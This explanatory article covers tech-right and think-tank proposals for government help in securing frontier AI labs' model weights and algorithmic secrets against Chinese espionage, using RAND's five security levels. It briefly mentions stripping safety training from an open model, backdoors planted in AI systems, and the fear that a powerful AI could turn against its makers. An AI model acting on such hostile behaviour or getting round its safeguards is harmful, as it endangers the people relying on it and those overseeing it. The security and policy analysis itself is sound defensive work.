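# Tech-right calls for government help in protecting frontier AI labs from Chinese espionage

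## What spies could take from an AI lab, and who wants the government to help

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Since 2023 some American writers have urged the federal government to help these companies keep their technology out of Chinese hands. Many of them work at or close to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank. They belong to the "tech right", a loose label for writers, investors and officials who combine support for technology companies and deregulation with nationalist aims, above all in competition with China. These writers oppose most rules on AI developers but want the state to do more against espionage. They want it to help build data centres that can withstand a foreign intelligence service, tell labs what it knows about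 attackers, clear lab staff for classified information, and have FBI counterintelligence agents help protect the labs.

How much of this a lab needs depends on what the spy is after.

### Weights, secrets and outputs

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate. It singles out the weights because they combine everything expensive about building a model: the data, the computing time and the unpublished technique. A thief avoids those expenses. The report put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at a reported $78 million, and the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also escapes the owner's controls, and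 the lab cannot recall the stolen copy. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, describes how his research group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, a model Meta had released openly, for a few hundred dollars.

Losing unpublished know-how does damage more slowly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines these algorithmic secrets as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include ways of cleaning training data, methods of refining a model after its main training, and techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so a few years' worth of secrets can replace a great many chips.

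A thief needs chips, data and good engineers to use a stolen secret. With those, the secret can improve every model the thief trains from then on, whereas stolen weights are a single model that slowly goes out of date. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgments of its answers. A spy who obtained the method before it was published would have had no model to deploy, but could have made each later model far more usable.

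Algorithmic secrets are also harder to protect than weights. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in conversation. In the best-known criminal case, the Google engineer Linwei Ding took documents, not weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways an adversary could get algorithmic secrets, six of them specific to this kind of asset. The twenty specialists they consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who talk too much. That is a small panel, but the worry makes sense because employees can pass on secrets from memory.

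The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the research so that no single employee knows all of it. The strictest level would ban working from home on the most sensitive secrets, restrict travel and perhaps house researchers on site. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, doubts that labs could adopt the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes, because she expects it to reduce their productivity too much.

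AI labs sell their models' outputs, so an outsider can collect answers in bulk without breaking in and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, Andrew Lohn (2026) notes that distillation exploits the model's normal operation and that it is unclear whether existing American law forbids it. The copier gets some of the model's abilities but not its weights, and still needs its own computing power. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) nonetheless attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

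It is not clear how much China wants to steal from American labs. Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that American companies compete to build the most capable system, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption by offering free models that are good enough for many uses. Beijing blocks American AI services. As of April 2026 it had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had newly agreed to sell, and it has reason to fear hidden triggers in foreign models. But Lohn sees the motives for theft growing. The best models now give an edge in hacking. Anthropic had kept one of them, Mythos, from the public, so a Chinese agency that wanted to know what it could do would have to steal it. Labs that use such models to find software flaws also hold backlogs of thousands of new ones, which are also worth stealing.

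### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report grades a lab's defences from security level 1 (SL1) to 5 (SL5), based on which attackers they would probably stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 specialists, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by headcount, time and money, then worked out what a lab would need to defend against each class.

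| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that let staff use the weights but not copy them, an insider-threat programme |
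| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Weights on an isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

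The last two rows differ as much in how highly the attacker prioritizes the target as in the attacker's skill. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year but reserves SL5-class operations for a handful of targets. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand such attacks.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being and thought a lab would probably need the national security community's help to reach it. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the lab a priority. If the pessimists are right, a federal programme of hardened facilities would delay a determined state and make its attack harder, but would not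 keep it out.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five classes of attacker to algorithmic secrets, but set out separate levels of defence. They add that a lab may reasonably be at different levels for each asset, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic secrets.

### Why a slow connection is a defence

The hardware limit on outgoing data, one of the SL4 measures, slows the theft of a model's weights. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, an intruder could copy it overnight, in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, during which the security team could notice the steady, unexplained outflow. If hardware enforces the cap, an intruder who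 has taken over the software still cannot lift it.

Text takes up very little data by comparison. At six bytes a word, 10 megabits a second carries about 200,000 English words a second, so a cap that severely slows a thief can leave room for a good deal of ordinary business.

RAND's experts still disagreed sharply about this measure. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate use, while others said it would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. The arithmetic gives the doubters some support. Stretching the copy to eighteen days helps only if somebody is watching, and RAND observes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. To make the copy take a full year, the lab would have to cap the line at about half a megabit a second.

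The cap on outgoing bandwidth protects only the model weights. A ten-page note on a training method would still get through in a fraction of a second, and distillers train their own models on answers that the lab intends to send out.

### Where the labs stand

Labs do not publish their level on RAND's scale, so outsiders estimate it. In February 2024 Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart put most of them at the end of SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced labs starting on SL4 and some labs far lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, rates the frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. By these estimates, the industry rose about one level at most in two years.

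The same essay lists recent lapses. The most serious is a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Reaching the model does not mean the group stole its weights, but SL3 is supposed to deal with this kind of misused access, so the incident casts some doubt on the rating.

None of the three estimates is based on an inspection of the labs, and Thiergart says hers is a personal assessment. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls that an organisation could put in place within six to 12 months, which suggests that RAND considers work on SL3 unfinished. Even if the most generous estimate is right, the labs have defences against criminals and disgruntled staff, but not against China's intelligence services.

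Ladish doubts that the market will close the gap. He argues that commercial self-interest might get a company to SL3, and some companies to SL4. He guesses that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, and any company that paid for it would fall behind rivals that did not. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post otherwise critical of the labs, similarly argues, on safety grounds, that even a cautious company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would then take the lead.

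Thiergart thinks SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires industry and government to work together. She co-leads a task force of about 40 people who want to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives a target date of 2028 or 2029.

### What federal agencies can already do

The US government routinely offers private companies some help, most of it voluntary. The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States. It investigates suspected spies and thieves, and can warn a company that someone is targeting it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, runs an AI Security Center and a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center that, according to Lohn, can exchange threat intelligence with companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security,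 issues warnings and can coordinate information sharing among companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with labs. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, these agreements reached all five leading American labs in 2026. A typical example of government help is the joint warning of September 2026, in which the NSA, the FBI and CISA described distillation tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). These agencies do not ordinarily run a private company's defences, vet its whole staff or pay for its buildings. Lohn also describes CISA as short of people after layoffs, unsure of its leadership and interrupted by government shutdowns.

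Companies in other dangerous industries, including nuclear, chemicals and health care, must meet enforced security standards rather than rely only on offers of help. RAND examined how those industries are regulated in 2025 for lessons that AI developers and the government might use. Lohn goes further and suggests that CISA might be able to order AI companies to adopt security measures, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways.

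### The writers and their institutes

The tech-right writers who want more help than this do not all propose the same policies. The main figure at FAI is Samuel Hammond, its director of AI policy and chief economist. FAI research fellow Daniel King gave technical assistance on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, a bill against unauthorised distillation. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, was a senior fellow at FAI until mid-2026, when he joined OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures. He remains a non-resident senior fellow there. Because he now works for a lab, he has a conflict of interest when writing about protecting labs that he did not have in his earlier essays.

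FAI credits policy ideas to its fellows by name. In the 2026 letter to supporters that announced Ball's move, it reported which of "Dean's" or "Daniel's" recommendations had made it into bills and executive orders. An essay by Hammond is therefore evidence of his own views but only weak evidence of his colleagues' views.

The fuller proposals come from three think tanks outside FAI, none of which represents it. The Institute for Progress works on science and innovation policy; it hosts events with FAI and shared a policy playbook with it in 2025. Former officials of the first Trump administration founded the America First Policy Institute. The Hudson Institute is older and conservative, and works mainly on defence and foreign policy. All three want American labs better protected against China, but they differ in what else they want from the labs.

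FAI deals with the labs regularly. According to the same letter, FAI was one of three organisations working with Anthropic on a review of how the company's models handle free expression. Chief executives of major labs signed an FAI-led open letter supporting mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. FAI has also launched a legal project to defend frontier technology, including AI, from "government overreach".

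None of this shows that the labs pay for FAI's work. FAI sells tickets and sponsorships for a gala at which an executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts, was due to speak, but this is little evidence of who funds its AI research. It is unclear whether labs or their investors finance the case for federal protection, at FAI or at the allied institutes. RAND discloses more about its funding. It attributes its studies of lab security to philanthropic gifts and grants and to its own operating income, and it publishes a list of donors to the centre that produced them. RAND is not part of the tech right, but the tech right's request relies on RAND's finding that a company probably cannot reach the highest levels of security alone.

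## From secure laboratories for safety to defence against China (2023–2024)

In May 2023, a year before RAND published its report on model weights, FAI's Samuel Hammond called on the government to build AI data centres under the highest security to contain dangerous AI systems. Over the next year and a half, other writers argued for similar fortified sites to protect against Chinese spies.

### Hammond's Manhattan Project for AI safety

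Hammond (2023), in *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, an essay for *Politico*, feared that a superintelligent machine might turn against the people who built it. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a very powerful AI keeps to its makers' goals, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Hammond thought the government should spend heavily on models with no commercial use to study how they go wrong, because private labs would not. He modelled his proposal on the wartime atomic bomb programme, which employed 129,000 people at its peak.

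He set out the details a week later in a longer post for FAI, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The project would have five functions:

1. Bring the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and slow the race among them.
2. Draw on the companies' staff to build government-owned data centres with an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks.
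3. Compel the companies to collaborate on safety research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities.
4. Give academics and other outsiders testbeds for studying the inner workings of large models.
5. Provide a cloud platform where the government could train models for its own use.

He estimated that training GPT-4 cost no more than $200 million. He thought that with several billion dollars, the government could train models well beyond what companies found economical and learn years early what such models could do. If one turned out to be hostile, he preferred to find out under controlled conditions.

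Hammond sorted AI work into three tiers, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories.

| Tier | Work it covers | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk work with existing large models, including nearly all commercial products | Nothing new |
| Orange | Medium-risk research, such as models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Disclose plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, keep the weights closed |
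| Red | High-risk research, including the largest training runs | Do the work under official oversight, with the largest runs only in government-owned data centres |

Officials could set the boundaries by the amount of computing power used in training and lower them as training methods became more efficient. The topic list for *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Wright and Hammond, 2023), an interview recorded later that month, sums up his position as letting "a thousand GPT-4 (but not GPT-5) plug-ins bloom". The free zone therefore ended at the best model of the day. Unless officials had later raised that boundary, every flagship model since would have needed at least outside audits.

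Hammond wanted to compel company leaders to join a venture overseen by officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, rather than have the White House merely invite them in for "tea and biscuits". His disclosure rules would have bound every AI company under American jurisdiction. Yet in the same post he attacked "reactive regulation", including a European plan to ban unlicensed models, and praised his project for standing outside the usual regulatory process. That distinction is hard to maintain in the red tier, where a company could train its largest model only in a government building under official supervision, which is tighter control than most licences impose.

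The *Politico* essay mentions neither China nor espionage, and the arms race Hammond hoped to prevent was among American companies. Some of his measures, such as the air gap and the top-secret sites reserved for red projects, would still have hindered a Chinese spy. But he designed the project for study and wanted more outsiders to examine the inside of large models, access that a counterintelligence officer would want to restrict. He also wrote of companies having "clearance" for red work but did not discuss how to vet their employees.

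### Andreessen and the "swiss cheese" labs

According to Fortune (2023), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that conversations about AI policy in Washington changed once China came up, and people suddenly wanted American technology companies to succeed and beat the Chinese. This anecdote, from an investor who opposed AI regulation, suggests why someone seeking help for the labs might emphasise China, but it is not evidence of any particular writer's motives.

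In March 2024 Andreessen called American AI labs the "security equivalent of swiss cheese" and said he assumed that China had fully penetrated them and was downloading their research and code every night. This is the most quoted claim about spies in the labs, though he offered no evidence for it. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, agreed that a state could easily steal the company's technology.

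Andreessen made the remark to mock the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb, though out of context it sounds like a plea for protection. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reports that he was arguing with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen drew the "obvious" conclusion that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately, then clarified that he did not want it to intervene. His point was that if AI really were like the bomb, nobody would leave it with a start-up with such poor security. He wanted people to drop the comparison instead, and with it the case for secrecy. He also attacked people like Khosla, whom he called "AI authoritarians".

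Andreessen preferred open release. Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), recorded at his firm's summit that year, covers why he thinks open-source AI matters for national security. As RAND points out, securing particular copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published the weights. Andreessen, one of the tech right's best-known investors, saw the supposed leaks as a reason to stop keeping secrets, so his remarks are poor evidence that the tech right wanted federal protection for the labs in early 2024.

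### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Three months later Leopold Aschenbrenner reprinted the swiss cheese passage, without the part about nationalisation, as evidence of how badly the labs guarded their secrets. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, who is not an FAI writer, in the spring of 2024. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Its chapter "Lock Down the Labs" contains the argument that Hammond's proposal lacked.

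Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4's weights would not help China much. He was more worried about the labs' unpublished methods, because he believed researchers were then inventing the techniques that would lead to AGI. He estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, which compounds to a factor of 100 over four years. He guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, so on his figures a single year of leaked secrets would cancel out the effect of the controls. He put the total advantage at stake at ten to a hundredfold. The hundredfold figure assumes that Chinese researchers would find none of the methods themselves.

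A lab with a future model that can do AI research could run many copies of it, have them build a better model, and repeat the process faster and faster. Aschenbrenner, like others, calls this an intelligence explosion. He argues that if China stole the model's weights just before the explosion began, it could start its own, even from far behind, and the American lead would vanish.

He cares about the lead partly for Hammond's reason. He argues that a lead of one or two years would let the United States pause, perhaps to spend an extra six months on alignment research, while a lead of one or two months would leave no time for safety. He also wants developers to build and test a possibly uncontrollable system in an air-gapped cluster first. The argument still included the fear of rogue AI, but theft by China had become the main reason to act.

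A weakness in this step is that a stolen model needs chips to run on, so a country short of chips might run fewer automated researchers than its rival. Aschenbrenner replies that China may be able to outbuild the United States in giant data centres, but that does not explain where it would get the chips.

He then argues that companies cannot stop a state on their own. State hackers regularly break into Microsoft, a far larger company than any AI start-up. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its top priority. Reducing the odds to single digits, the expert said, would require something close to a government project. Companies also lack the NSA's expertise and the government's powers to vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison.

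Aschenbrenner therefore asks the government for a great deal:

- air-gapped data centres, guarded like the most secure military bases, for running models as well as training them;
- close scrutiny of the whole hardware supply chain;
- security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave for research staff, who would all work in rooms built for handling classified information;
- continuous attempts by the NSA or a similar body to break in.

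He thought China had not yet grasped what AGI would mean, so the labs could add these protections gradually. They could start with the precautions of a secretive hedge fund and tighten them with the government's help as Chinese spying intensified. But he predicted that without better security the labs would leak key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

By the end of 2024 the emphasis on foreign enemies had spread well beyond him. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) complained that people now equated "AI safety" with checking companies' products. They proposed an "intelligence and defense agenda" focused on what hostile governments and other bad actors might do with advanced models. They still listed loss of control as a threat and took no position on how soon AGI might arrive. The phrase "Manhattan Project" had also become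 ambiguous. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, noted that people used it for a programme either to advance AI or to constrain it.

### What Gladstone heard, and what happened at OpenAI

Unlike Aschenbrenner, who had worked in a lab, Gladstone AI relied on what lab employees told it. The State Department had commissioned Gladstone, a small firm that briefs officials on AI, in 2022 to study the risks of advanced AI. For the resulting plan, *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) drew on conversations over thirteen months with more than 200 people, including formal and informal contacts at frontier labs. They warned that poor security could let someone steal the most advanced American systems and use them against the United States.

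In June 2024 the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone, described lab practices to The Washington Times (2024) after meeting insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. They said that employees took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work, and that some people ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. One lab's security official reportedly dismissed the risk of Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's own had appeared in China, but the brothers pointed out that a thief has no reason to reveal a stolen model.

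These accounts are hard to check. To protect its sources, Gladstone would not say which lab did what. The story about the security official reached the newspaper third-hand, after an insider told Edouard Harris about a conversation between the official and an AI worker. Several insiders described careless habits, and their stories are believable. But Edouard Harris also claimed that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", and the article describes only weak security, not any actual theft.

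The newspaper called the researchers "government-backed", but the State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views and was "just one of many sources" it might consult. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Gladstone again warned about Chinese espionage.

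A better-documented incident became public a month later. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an employee forum, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* report based on two anonymous sources. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and so did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

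The incident supports the complaint about weak security but is not evidence of Chinese theft. It also shows a difficulty for any federal protection scheme, because nobody told the FBI, which was better placed than OpenAI to judge whether a foreign service was behind the break-in. Aschenbrenner wrote to OpenAI's board afterwards that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China. OpenAI said his warnings had nothing to do with his dismissal. He said it had fired him for leaking other information, but that the real motive was political. His essay therefore combines inside knowledge with a grievance against his former employer.

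Lab executives at the time thought less was at stake. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the *Times* that theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Her answer applied only to the models of mid-2024, and by 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public.

People who worried about theft disagreed about how much to regulate the labs. Harris and colleagues at Gladstone wanted a new federal agency with power to license AI development, and a system of criminal and civil liability, which was far from what the tech right usually preferred. *A Playbook for AI Policy*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, recommends supporting American labs and removing regulatory bottlenecks while focusing government involvement on threats to national security. This was closer to the combination that FAI's writers would later defend.

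### Can a company hold off a state?

The case for federal help depends on the claim that a company cannot defend itself against a state. But even Aschenbrenner thinks private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage, and he points to trading firms that keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. Letting staff test models in a coffee shop is a lapse that a lab could fix without federal help.

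The claim is more plausible for an attack that a leading state makes a top priority. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected system from such an attack with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice, and that developing and installing the missing defences might take about five years. But RAND studied what companies could do and left out government action. Its statement that the highest security level would likely require help from the national security community is an informed judgment, and it did not test how much such help would achieve.

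Governments have also suffered security breaches. Aschenbrenner's list of past espionage successes includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government and the infiltration of an air-gapped nuclear weapons programme. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA files in 2013, the agency began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions and monitoring its staff for unusual behaviour. Companies can adopt both measures without federal help.

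The government also has no ready solution for models already in use. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to stop attackers from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. A government laboratory could avoid the problem by keeping its model offline, but companies whose business is selling access cannot.

The claim is strongest where the government has powers that companies lack, such as investigating employees' foreign ties and seeing some of what hostile intelligence services are doing. Companies also face legal limits on whom they may exclude. The Star reports that federal and Californian law prohibit OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality.

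If those powers were used, the labs could lose some of their best people. By one count cited by AI Frontiers, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and a background check can take months or even years. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Nevo answered that the strictest rules would cover only the small groups working directly with a frontier model's weights. This limit would answer much of Ball's objection for weights, but it would do little to protect unpublished methods, which many more people know. Aschenbrenner thinks a lab could restrict the details of each breakthrough to a few dozen people, though he says thousands had access to the most important secrets in 2024.

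In his account, labs are sometimes unwilling rather than unable to secure themselves. Like Ladish, Aschenbrenner thinks a lab that accepts burdensome security alone could lose ground to its rivals. He argues that the country as a whole is better off with protected research that moves 10 per cent slower than with research that is all stolen at once. That comparison assumes total theft, but the competitive problem exists even if spies take much less. Briefings, clearances and NSA testing would not solve it as long as each lab could decline the measures that slowed it down. A rule binding every lab would remove the disadvantage, and public money could offset part of it.

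## Hardened data centres in exchange for federal help (early 2025)

In early 2025 Tim Fist, director of emerging technology at the Institute for Progress (IFP), proposed a bargain in *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, an essay on the website rebuilding.tech. The government would help AI companies, which were short of electricity, get it years sooner. In return, it would ask them to defend their data centres against foreign states.

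The essay is a chapter of *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, a book of 27 policy proposals edited by Yu, Ruiz and colleagues (2025). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), IFP, American Compass and the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation published the book. FAI did much of the work. Three of the eight editors came from FAI, its fellow Kelvin Yu wrote the foreword, and, according to FAI's *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook Launch* (2025), it co-hosted the launch event in June.

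FAI thought Fist's plan was worth publishing, but the details are his. FAI's best-known writers on AI wrote chapters on other subjects, Samuel Hammond on the Small Business Administration and Dean Ball on critical minerals. Statecraft, IFP's newsletter, said the partner organisations "don't agree on everything", and gave tariffs as an example.

### What each side would give

A Special Compute Zone would be a region where companies could quickly build computer clusters drawing at least 5 gigawatts, roughly the demand of a few million American homes. A White House "czar" would pick the sites, favouring federal land, retired coal plants and places with nuclear power.

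The main help the government can offer is to reduce construction delays. Fist notes that electrical transformers take one to two years to arrive and that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, has reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Energy specialists told Gladstone AI, for its April 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project*, that a gas plant of several hundred megawatts takes five to seven years to build. Without delays over permits and parts, it would take just over two years.

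Fist would use three kinds of federal power to shorten the wait:

- Permits. Agencies would use emergency and national security exemptions from environmental law, and would routinely exempt early work such as site surveys.
- Priority orders. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Title I lets the government move an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Fist would use it for turbines, transformers and switchgear, and for materials such as the steel in transformer cores.
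- Loans. Title III of the same act would finance new kinds of power plant, such as small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal plants.

To get the loans, companies would have to invest in protecting their AI technology from sophisticated attackers and coordinate with the government on how to do it. Fist cites a 2009 grant programme for electricity grids and the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, as precedents for attaching such conditions to public money.

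The essay does not say what a company must install. IFP was more specific in its response to a White House request for ideas in February 2025. It proposed starting from existing standards, including the strictest tier of the Pentagon's rules for contractors and the high-security tier for cloud services sold to the government. It conceded that these do not fully protect AI infrastructure against the best attackers. The think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts for its report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* and found that nobody had written a standard specifically for AI data centres.

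*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), warns that monitoring tools built for office networks may not cope with the volume of data in an AI cluster. Existing standards also rarely call for adequate control of "emanations", the electromagnetic and other signals that equipment gives off, except at classified sites. Until a dedicated standard exists, FAI recommends starting from a proven baseline and adding requirements for AI.

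Part of Fist's plan was already federal policy. Six days before leaving office in January 2025, President Biden signed an executive order that opened federal land to frontier AI data centres. Fist objected that the order lacked a full plan for faster permits or scarce equipment, required clean energy when he thought gas turbines were unavoidable in the short term, and set security requirements that were too weak. President Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with an order on faster permitting, which Cowan, in *The Soldier's Servant*, describes as the same policy on a larger scale without the climate conditions. This met Fist's objection about energy, but revoking Biden's order also cancelled the security requirements he had wanted to strengthen.

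### Help with security

Besides power and permits, companies in the zones would get direct help with security. Fist wants to enlist eight federal bodies, from the Department of Energy to the CIA, but mostly does not say which would do what. RAND's Sella Nevo assigns many of the same jobs to particular agencies in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for IFP that sets out a national programme to reach the top of RAND's scale.

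| Help | What it should stop | Who would provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts who advise builders and operators on weak points | Theft, sabotage and attacks that shut a site down | Intelligence agencies (Fist) |
| Help with the design of data centres and the network links between them | Flaws that are very hard to fix after construction, such as leaking signals | Intelligence and national security agencies (*America's Superintelligence Project*) |
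| Test attacks by a federal team | Holes that commercial testers would miss | NSA, US Cyber Command and CIA (Nevo) |
| Faster background screening | Spies and saboteurs among staff with access to sensitive hardware or data | CISA with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (Nevo) |
| Tracking and guarding of shipments, and checks on devices as they arrive | Tampering with equipment on its way to the site | Fist names no agency |
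| Research on secure hardware | Theft of secrets by someone who can open the chips or measure their signals | National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (Nevo) |

The first three are the hardest to get from a private supplier. Gladstone's researchers toured an AI data centre in November 2024 with former special forces operators. The operators asked who had made the fire alarms and which construction company had won the contract. Builders do not usually consider such questions, and the government keeps secret much of what it knows about foreign methods. Nevo wants the federal team to attack important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins, deception of staff and the login of a simulated rogue employee. Companies would have to fix serious faults quickly.

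Guarded shipments would prevent tampering in transit but not in the factory. Gladstone warns that inspecting equipment on arrival is inadequate against a country that controls much of the supply chain, as China does.

The hardware research would include "confidential computing", which protects data even while a chip is processing it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. According to IFP, Nvidia's latest chips offered this for a single rack of servers in 2025, but not robustly enough to cover the whole cluster that a large AI system needs.

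### Why a lab would not pay for this alone

Like Ladish and Aschenbrenner, Fist argues that a lab may fall behind its rivals if it is the only one paying for strong security. Fist calls this a market failure.

In an example with invented numbers, two labs each earn 10 a year before security costs. A lab that secures its data centres loses 3 to spending and reduced speed, while one that doesn't loses an expected 4 to theft. If only one lab secures its data centres, it releases its models later and also loses 3 in sales to the other. In each cell, Lab A's result comes first.

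| | Lab B secures | Lab B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A secures | 7, 7 | 4, 9 |
| Lab A does not | 9, 4 | 6, 6 |

Lab A gains 2 by skipping security, whatever Lab B does. Lab B faces the same choice, so both skip it and earn 6, although each would earn 7 if both were secure. A private promise to adopt security would be fragile, because each lab would gain 2 by breaking it and neither could easily check on the other.

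The government can change this by paying any lab that secures itself or by making both do it. With the same invented numbers, Lab A's options become:

| Policy | If Lab B secures, A earns | If Lab B does not, A earns | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 with security, 9 without | 4 with, 6 without | Stay insecure |
| Subsidy of 1 | 8 with, 9 without | 5 with, 6 without | Stay insecure |
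| Subsidy of 3 | 10 with, 9 without | 7 with, 6 without | Secure |
| Rule binding both labs | 7 with | Cannot happen | Secure |

Fist's bargain works like the subsidy, with the help coming as permits, loans and places in the queue for turbines. It changes a lab's choice only if the lab values these more than the advantage of staying insecure, which is 2 here. A lab that already has a power supply has less reason to sign. Gladstone reports that Elon Musk's xAI got its Memphis data centre running in record time by bringing in gas turbines itself.

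The example also makes the labs look better by assuming that security pays for itself if every lab buys it. If security costs 5 instead of 3, two secure labs earn 5 each and two insecure labs earn 6 each, so both have a commercial reason to oppose even a rule that treats them equally. The case for security then depends on harm to other people. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime, which costs the company nothing in peacetime. If Ladish is anywhere near right that SL5 would take a third of a lab's budget, the higher-cost case probably describes SL5 better.

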